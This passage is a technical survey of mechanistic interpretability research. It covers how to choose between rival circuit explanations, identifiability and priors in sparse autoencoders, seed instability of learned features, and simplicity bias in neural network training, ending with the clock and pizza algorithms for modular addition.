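An explanation can be short without being helpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They also distinguish three kinds of simplicity that may rank explanations differently: the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it given what we already know, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

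In *Evaluating Explanations*, they put simplicity on a longer list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, which includes the following:

| Virtue | An explanation has more of it if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | it makes the data it was fitted to more probable |
| Precision | it makes narrower predictions |
| Co-explanation | it accounts for connections between observations |
| Fruitfulness | it makes new data more probable |
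| Hard-to-varyness | any small change would make it less accurate or more complex without compensation |
| Nomologicity | it appeals to general laws rather than coincidences |

They give formulas for many of these. For example, the co-explanation of an explanation E for the observations x₁ to xₙ is

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

If E gives each of two outputs a probability of one half but implies that they are always equal, their joint probability is one half instead of one quarter, so E's co-explanation is one bit.

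Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness is the most useful addition to simplicity, because a lookup table can be accurate without predicting anything for new inputs. But the XOR networks have no new inputs to predict, so researchers cannot use fruitfulness to choose between the 24 interpretations unless they also collect data from interventions. When one explanation is simpler and another more fruitful, researchers still have to decide how much each virtue counts.

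### Explanations that only have to predict and control

Another response is to stop looking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic stance in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. They also think the dispute over dormant pathways is resolved once both sides state their goals, because researchers can use the directions that DAS finds to predict and change a model's outputs.

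The comparison with physics depends on the two theories agreeing about every possible experiment, but rival explanations of a network may agree only about the experiments researchers have already done. In the XOR circuit, for example, no input makes NOR true and NAND false, so two gates that differ only in that case give the same outputs for every input. They would give different outputs if a researcher forced the neurons into that combination.

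*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives a more realistic example. The model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for questions about other countries.

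These neurons might carry information about the particular capital, or they might supply a constant signal that later layers need for every question. Both explanations predict the effect of setting the neurons to zero, but they make different predictions about replacing the neurons' values with those from another question. This replacement had almost no effect, which favours the constant signal. The neurons' activations also hardly varied between questions.

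Either explanation would be enough for someone who only wants to make the model's answers less reliable, but the first would mislead someone who wants to change which city the model names as the capital of France. A claim that an explanation is good enough for prediction and control therefore has to specify which interventions it covers.

In the paper's second experiment, several explanations did serve the same purpose. Three models with one to two billion parameters answered questions that require an intermediate step. To answer "Scar", for example, a model first has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of these 28, at least two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to produce this effect. Anyone who wants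 the model to answer "Simba" can use either subset. The choice of neurons still depends on the question, because each group had much weaker effects on other questions.

Studies of larger circuits also disagree about whether alternatives are interchangeable. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had identical functions, which the paper likens to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested rival circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The pragmatic reply is convincing when circuits are interchangeable. When they are not, the choice of circuit affects the predictions, so a researcher who picks one without further tests may predict the wrong behaviour.

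### Deciding whether two interpretations are the same

If two explanations amount to the same thing, there is no need to choose between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a criterion for this. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Nobody can list all of them, so the paper estimates equivalence with a procedure called Congruity, which works even if nobody knows what the interpretations are:

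1. The researcher takes two networks that perform the same task and finds the components of each that do not affect its behaviour on that task.
2. She alters these components to produce variants of each network, which should have the same interpretation as the original.
3. For each network, she checks whether a variant of it is closer to it than the other network is. She measures closeness by how well a linear map converts the internal representations of one into those of the other.
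4. She repeats this n times, which gives 2n comparisons, and counts the number s in which the network's own variant was at least as close.

The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If both networks have the same interpretation, the other network should be closer than a network's own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0. For example, if ten repetitions give 20 comparisons and the networks' own variants are closer in 12 of them, the score is 0.8.

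The paper tested the procedure on a task with known answers, which was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list first, and two others used counting to detect duplicates. The test used 100 transformers for each algorithm, all with an accuracy of at least 96%. Congruity was high for transformers with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore distinguished mechanisms that the outputs could not.

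The procedure also gave sensible results for language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models of different sizes and another in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one almost twenty times its size.

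However, the first step requires knowing which components do not matter. For the language models, this came from circuits other researchers had found, and different circuits could lead to different variants. The criterion also depends on how detailed the interpretations are. The paper proves that similar representations imply less about equivalence when an interpretation fits a wide variety of networks. In the extreme case, the interpretation specifies only the network's outputs, so every network that gives those outputs implements it. At that level of detail, the sorting and counting algorithms are equivalent.

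## Sparse feature dictionaries and the priors built into them

To describe an algorithm inside a language model, a researcher first has to know what the model's activations represent. Nobody has a full list of the things they might represent, so many researchers use an unsupervised method, which finds a set of features in unlabeled activations. Different sets of features can account for the same activations equally well, so the result depends on the constraints and priors built into the method.

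### Rotating independent factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that looking for features that vary independently of one another is not enough. They studied methods that try to recover the factors behind a set of images, such as the size and brightness of an object, and give each factor its own coordinate.

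Suppose that size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new factors are also independent and standard normal, because rotation doesn't change the original distribution. A second model could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and produce the same images with the same probabilities, but a change in size alone would change both of its factors.

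The proof extends this to any independent factors that have a probability density. It converts each factor to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the result, and converts it back. Suppose two factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. The point (0.50, 0.50) becomes (0, 0), which the rotation doesn't move, so it converts back to (0.50, 0.50). The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71), and converts back to (0.76, 0.76). Raising only the first original factor therefore raises both new factors, even though the new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

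*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help, because both models give the images the same distribution. A method therefore needs either some supervision or constraints on both the model and the data. The constraints on the model make it favour particular solutions, and the constraints on the data ensure that those solutions are the true ones.

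Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. They note that the theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit.

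### When a dictionary is identifiable

One such structure is linear mixing. Rotating the evenly spread factors without matching percentiles turns a square of points into a tilted square. The coordinates of the tilted square are not independent, because a point with an extreme value on one coordinate can take only a narrow range of values on the other. A researcher who knows that the factors are independent, non-normal and mixed linearly can therefore recover them from the shape of the data. Pierre Comon published this identifiability result in 1994.

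Sparsity can also help identify an unknown dictionary of directions. If each activation vector is a positive multiple of a single dictionary entry, the data lie on rays from the origin, and each ray points along one entry. A rotated dictionary could produce the same vectors, but it would need more than one entry for most of them.

If each vector combines up to k entries, its code might be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. Two different codes for the same vector would give a combination of at most 2k entries that adds up to zero. This cannot happen if the entries are close enough to perpendicular. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the classical condition

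$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

under which the overlaps of one entry with the other 2k − 1 are too small to cancel it.

This condition is strict. In 768 dimensions, the size of the activations in the smallest GPT-2 model, any dictionary of 16,384 entries includes two whose cosine similarity has an absolute value of at least 0.035. The guarantee can therefore apply only to codes with at most 14 active entries, while researchers often allow 64 or more. The guarantee covers the worst case, so typical codes may still be unique when the condition fails.

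The dictionary itself is harder to identify. In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that noise-free data determine it, up to the order and scale of its entries, if each vector uses few enough entries and every combination of that many entries occurs often enough. A dictionary of 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time has more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, so no dataset could contain them all, though weaker conditions may be enough.

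### The penalty as a prior

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier learn such a dictionary. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, whose entries are called latents, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

$$z=g(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz$$

Here g is a nonlinear function, the columns of D are the directions, and the decoder's constant term is left out for simplicity. The original version uses ReLU for g and minimises

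$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0$$

averaged over many activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use a Bayesian reading of this objective that goes back to work on sparse coding in neuroscience. Suppose that x equals Dz plus normal noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, and that each latent has an independent exponential prior with mean s. Bayes' rule then gives

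$$-\log P(z\mid x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\frac1s\sum_j z_j+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into the SAE objective with λ = 2σ²/s. The reconstruction error is the likelihood term and the penalty is the prior, so a code that minimises the objective is the most probable code for that dictionary. A larger λ corresponds to noisier activations or to latents that are usually smaller.

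The prior affects the code even when the dictionary has only one direction, of length 1. When λ is 1, an activation of 3 along that direction has a code of 2.5, which minimizes (3 − z)² + z, and an activation of 0.4 has a code of 0.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty. They keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. This hard constraint is equivalent to giving codes with more than k active latents a prior probability of zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size.

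### What each encoder can isolate

Besides its sparsity prior, an SAE has the constraint that its encoder must compute the code in one step, from weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this step determines which concepts a single latent can isolate.

Each encoder can be described as a projection. After computing the weighted sums, a ReLU encoder outputs the nearest vector with no negative entries, and a TopK encoder outputs the nearest such vector with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with on-off thresholds. The set of allowed vectors determines the shape of a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. For each latent to respond to one concept, the concepts must be arranged in regions of that shape.

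| Encoder | Receptive field of a latent | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a hyperplane | Those a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | A union of pyramids | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1, 3 and 5. A ReLU latent can respond only above or only below some threshold, so it can isolate the concept at 1 or the one at 5, but not the one at 3. A TopK encoder without constant terms cannot isolate any of them, because moving further in that direction multiplies all the weighted sums by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. TopK also uses the same number of latents for a concept that varies in 60 dimensions as for one that varies in six.

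Earlier research suggests that real networks contain concepts like these. For example, language models seem to represent truth along one dimension but the days of the week on a circle in two. Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed an encoder for concepts that no flat boundary separates and that differ in dimension. It is called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, and gives each latent a prototype, which is a point wᵢ in activation space:

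$$z=\operatorname{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert x-w_1\rVert^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\lVert x-w_s\rVert^2\big)$$

Sparsemax returns the vector nearest to its input whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. Many of these entries are usually zero, but the number of zeros can vary from one input to the next. With prototypes at 1, 3 and 5 and λ = 1, an activation of 3.2 activates only the middle latent. An activation of 3.9 is almost halfway between 3 and 5, so its code gives 0.7 to the middle latent and 0.3 to the last.

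Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on two artificial datasets made of clusters, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. On the two-dimensional dataset, ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a concept that a line could separate from the others, but no more than about 0.5 on a concept that no line could separate. TopK had moderate scores on both concepts, and SpaDE reached 1 on both. The second dataset had five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more latents for the larger clusters.

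These results confirm the geometry, but the researchers had built the difficulties into the data. Two further tests used activations from trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the most specific latents for all ten image classes and matched four of them perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

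SpaDE replaces the earlier constraints with the constraint that concepts are separated by distance. Its latents can become too specialised and split one concept into several parts. The tests used only mutually exclusive concepts, such as image classes, but a sentence usually involves several concepts at once.

Several latents together can isolate a concept that a single latent cannot, in that only the concept's examples activate all of them. In the example, one ReLU latent responds above 2 and another responds below 4, so only the concept at 3 activates both. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if no other example lies inside the smallest convex region that contains it. No such group could isolate a concept consisting of the points at 1 and 5, because 3 lies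 between them. On an artificial concept surrounded by others, combining seven ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887, and combining three TopK latents raised it from 0.441 to 0.958.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether human labels are the right standard. They searched 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B for a latent for each initial letter. The active region matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The best latent for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", as if the concept were a letter near the start of a word. A low F1 can therefore mean that the SAE missed one of the network's concepts, or that the network's concept differs from the researcher's.

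### Positions in a text

SAEs treat a text as a collection of separate activations, one for each token. The objective adds up the penalties at all positions, so the corresponding prior multiplies:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t)$$

Lubana and colleagues infer from this that, under the prior, the concepts at one position are independent of those at any other, and that the number of active concepts has the same distribution at every position. In a story about Harry Potter, the prior penalizes activating a "Harry Potter" latent as much at the fiftieth word as at the first.

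Neither property fits the language models examined. The number of dimensions in which activations vary rose steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between positions also changed as the text went on. Projecting an activation onto those of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variance. Some of this would be expected anyway, because 500 vectors can span many dimensions, but the activations were clearly more structured than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant.

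The data can outweigh a prior that treats positions as independent, so the fitted codes need not be independent. The fixed limit on the number of latents affects the codes more directly and can break a continuous structure into pieces. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an accurate SAE can use no more latents than there are dimensions in which the activations vary locally, some neighbouring activations must use different latents.

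Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

$$x_t\approx D\,(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p from earlier positions, weighting them based on the current activation. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes the novel code z_n from what remains of the activation. Only the novel code has a sparsity penalty, and therefore a prior that treats positions as independent, so the predictable code can stay similar from word to word without increasing the penalty.

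On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, but its codes contained different information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each code's pattern of similarities matched each part.

| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
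| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the budget for a batch of inputs instead of for each one.

In stories, predictable codes were similar within an event and changed between events, while standard SAE codes mainly grouped repeated words. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, clustering the SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, with "old man" as a phrase, while clustering the predictable codes gave the correct one. In conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's, although the researchers had trained the method on a model without chat training.

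A combination of earlier activations tends to change slowly whatever the network does, so smooth codes are partly a product of the method. An intervention is a better test. Lubana and colleagues gave the model a random walk through a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, the model's predictions followed the connections in the graph. Replacing the last token's representation with that of another node should then make the model predict that node's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine nodes with predictable codes and for none with the other codes.

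The method also had trouble with other models and layers. When Lubana and colleagues trained it on Llama models, the novel part often suddenly became dominant and the predictable part went unused. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK solved this. In a Llama layer about four fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that deep layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token, in which case standard SAEs may have the right prior there. They also acknowledge that novel information at different positions need not be independent, and that using a single attention layer limits which dependencies the method can find.

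### Concepts on curved surfaces

An SAE represents each concept by directions, but some concepts vary along a curve or a surface. Bhalla and colleagues found several such concepts in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, including weekdays, which lie on a circle, and colours, which lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the model uses this structure.

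They describe an activation as a sum of points from a few such surfaces, called manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE could handle the circle of days in several ways:

| Regime | Latents used for the circle |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere, spanning the plane of the circle |
| Shattering | A different latent for each part of the circle |
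| Dilution | Many overlapping latents, with no small group that suffices |

All three can reconstruct the activations well, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which one has occurred. In artificial data where each vector combined points from known manifolds, capture was best with a budget of about four latents and worse with more or fewer.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs with five kinds of encoder on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, some latents were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade. Someone who examined one of these latents by itself would have no reason to suspect a continuous scale of years.

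Researchers can partly undo this fragmentation by looking for latents that are active together more often, or much less often, than their individual frequencies would predict. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these dependencies and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts, which they had not been looking for. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed. They call their statistical approach a workaround because it is unreliable when latents belong to several groups, and they would prefer methods that search for manifolds directly.

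### Different seeds and sizes

A dictionary that reflected only the network should not depend on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

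By this standard, the two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents, while the two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, so the choice of encoder affects how consistently latents are found as well as which ones are found.

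Latents that appeared only once were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

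Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% of latents shared, but that these studies used ReLU encoders and smaller dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

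Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Automatic explanations of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words, and "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and initialized new SAEs with the most reproducible ones, which made the dictionaries more stable without reducing accuracy.

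They also argue that unstable latents are more than noise. Individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered a similar subspace each time, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random subspace of that size captures 60% of an arbitrary vector's variance on average. Two other results are more specific. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. In artificial data with known features in a small subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

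This is the same rotational ambiguity, limited to part of the space. Bhalla and colleagues expect it wherever concepts lie on manifolds, because an SAE can divide a circle, for example, into arcs in many equally good ways. On this view, researchers should check whether the whole circle, rather than each arc, reappears when they retrain the SAE with a new seed.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes how finely the SAE divides concepts. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents are therefore not canonical units of analysis. A general latent in a small SAE may correspond to several specific ones in a larger SAE, and another SAE trained on the dictionary itself can split latents further. The general latent can also fail to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. If a large SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", the first may not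 activate on "lion". Minimum-description-length SAEs offer one way to choose a size, but the choice depends on how one counts the bits.

### Networks with random weights

Features that reappear with every seed may still be artifacts of the method, since all the runs share its prior. One control is to apply the method to an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce latents with plausible automatically generated explanations.

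The explanations may still be true. A transformer with random weights passes on information about its input, as Sutter and colleagues' result on distinct activations implies, so a latent may correctly indicate that the current token is a percentage sign. But that latent describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute, so a good explanation score cannot show that a feature belongs to a learned mechanism. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that studies of SAEs need random networks as controls.

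### Fitting the prior to the data

Measuring the activations before choosing a prior is better than relying on a default. If the number of dimensions the activations occupy rises with position in a text, a method with a fixed number of active latents will fit some positions badly, and researchers can find this out without interpreting any latents. SpaDE and Temporal Feature Analysis both address a mismatch between the usual assumptions and the data. SpaDE's latents matched single concepts more closely than those of the other encoders, and the predictable codes from Temporal Feature Analysis followed the events of a story, which standard SAE codes did not.

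However, the measurements support only part of the prior. A correlation between positions does not imply that the network separates old information from new, and a sum of the two parts is only one way to model the correlation. Hindupur and colleagues based their two properties on concepts that other researchers had already found, such as the days of the week. An encoder designed around known concepts may miss unknown ones with a different geometry, and good reconstruction would not reveal the omission.

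A prior can fit a network's activations by capturing the structure of the input text more than that of the network. Texts repeat names and stay on a topic, so even a random-weight transformer's activations should be partly predictable from context. If the predictable codes of such a transformer also followed the events of a story, finding events in a trained model's codes would be weak evidence about what the model had learned. Swapping codes and observing the outputs tests what the model learned more directly, because a random transformer has no learned predictions to redirect.

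## Using knowledge of training as a prior

The priors in earlier sections came from researchers' choices, such as which descriptions count as simple or what shapes concepts can take. Knowledge of training could supply a prior instead. If researchers knew how often a training procedure produces each mechanism, they could use those frequencies as prior probabilities and check them by training more networks.

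### Random weights and simple functions

Even before training, some functions are far more likely than others. Consider a neuron with one binary input x that outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the probability is 3/8 that the neuron outputs 0 for both inputs, 3/8 that it outputs 1 for both, 1/8 that it copies x, and 1/8 that it reverses x. The constant functions are more likely because b is part of the sum for both inputs, so b and w + b usually have the same sign.

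Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that deep networks have a much stronger bias of this kind. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. If the map itself has a short description, the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f satisfies

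$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The idea behind the bound is that a common function has a short description. Given the map, we can assign short labels to common functions, so about 10 bits are enough to name a function that random weights produce once in 1,024 draws. A complex function has no such short description and must therefore be rare.

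The bound doesn't show that a map is biased, because it would also hold if every function were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tested a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. With equal probabilities, even ten billion random settings of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In the experiment, many functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequency of the function in rank r was close to

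$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}$$

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean formula, gave similar results but differed in which regularities they recognised.

### Training compared with random sampling

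Engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing weights at random, so the bias matters only if it survives training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two distributions over functions. One comes from training many networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights on small batches of examples. The other is what we would get by drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. For a function f that fits the training set S, the latter is

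$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. All such functions have a likelihood of 1, so only the prior distinguishes them.

Drawing random weights until a large network fits its training set would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which describe the outputs of infinitely wide networks with random weights. In their main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, so 2^100 possible functions fit the training set. They trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the probabilities of individual functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average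 error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

The match was imperfect. The optimiser and batch size changed the probabilities slightly, and the match was looser for some loss functions, possibly because of the approximations involved. But most of the preference for functions that generalise was present before training.

These experiments left open whether the bias towards simple functions caused the good generalisation or only accompanied it, because researchers could not change the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it by using networks with the tanh function instead of ReLU and drawing their initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more common in tanh networks. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a seven-bit function and tested them on the other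 64. The networks with a weaker bias generalised much worse when the target function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

A modest weakening of the bias has a large effect because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to

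$$2^K\cdot 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When α is 0.9, a complexity of 120 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one of 20 bits. The least biased network in the experiment still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

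Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level by the chance that its most accurate functions would fit m random training examples, which is (1 − ε)^m for a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions captured the main trends for networks trained by SGD. Mingard and colleagues also expect that SGD helps networks learn useful features, and that the recent success of models such as GPT-4 probably depends on further biases from the optimiser, beyond simplicity.

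### From functions to mechanisms

All of this concerns which function a network learns, while the question here is how it computes that function. The probability of a function is the sum over all the mechanisms M that compute it:

$$P(f)=\sum_{M\text{ computes }f}P(M)$$

Knowing how likely a function is overall doesn't determine how likely each mechanism that computes it is. Parity might be likely because random weights often produce a running XOR, or because they produce many redundant lookup trees that are each less likely. The trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to in-context learning has the same limitation. The agreement between SGD and Gaussian processes doesn't help either, since a Gaussian process describes only a network's outputs and has no hidden features that adapt to the data.

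To form a prior over mechanisms, researchers therefore have to look inside many networks that compute the same function. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of adding these points.

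On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To compute 10 + 3, the clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°. The average of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling this gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around such lines resemble slices of a pizza.

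The algorithms give different scores, or logits, to a possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers,

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

| Numbers | Correct answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

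In the last row, the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre and has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

The clock algorithm requires multiplying coordinates of the two numbers, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues therefore expected a transformer with constant attention to favour the pizza algorithm. When they isolated each of the three main circles in such a network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the logits for correct answers depended much less on the distance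 between the numbers, as the clock formula predicts. Knowing the architecture thus seemed to provide a prior over mechanisms.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this conclusion. They start from the observation that a neuron in the first layer after attention receives approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_R)$$

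where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on one of the circles. If φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, the neurons depend only on the sum of the two points, which is the pizza representation. If the two phases are independent, the neurons keep the points separate, which requires four coordinates instead of two. Neither case gives the clock representation.

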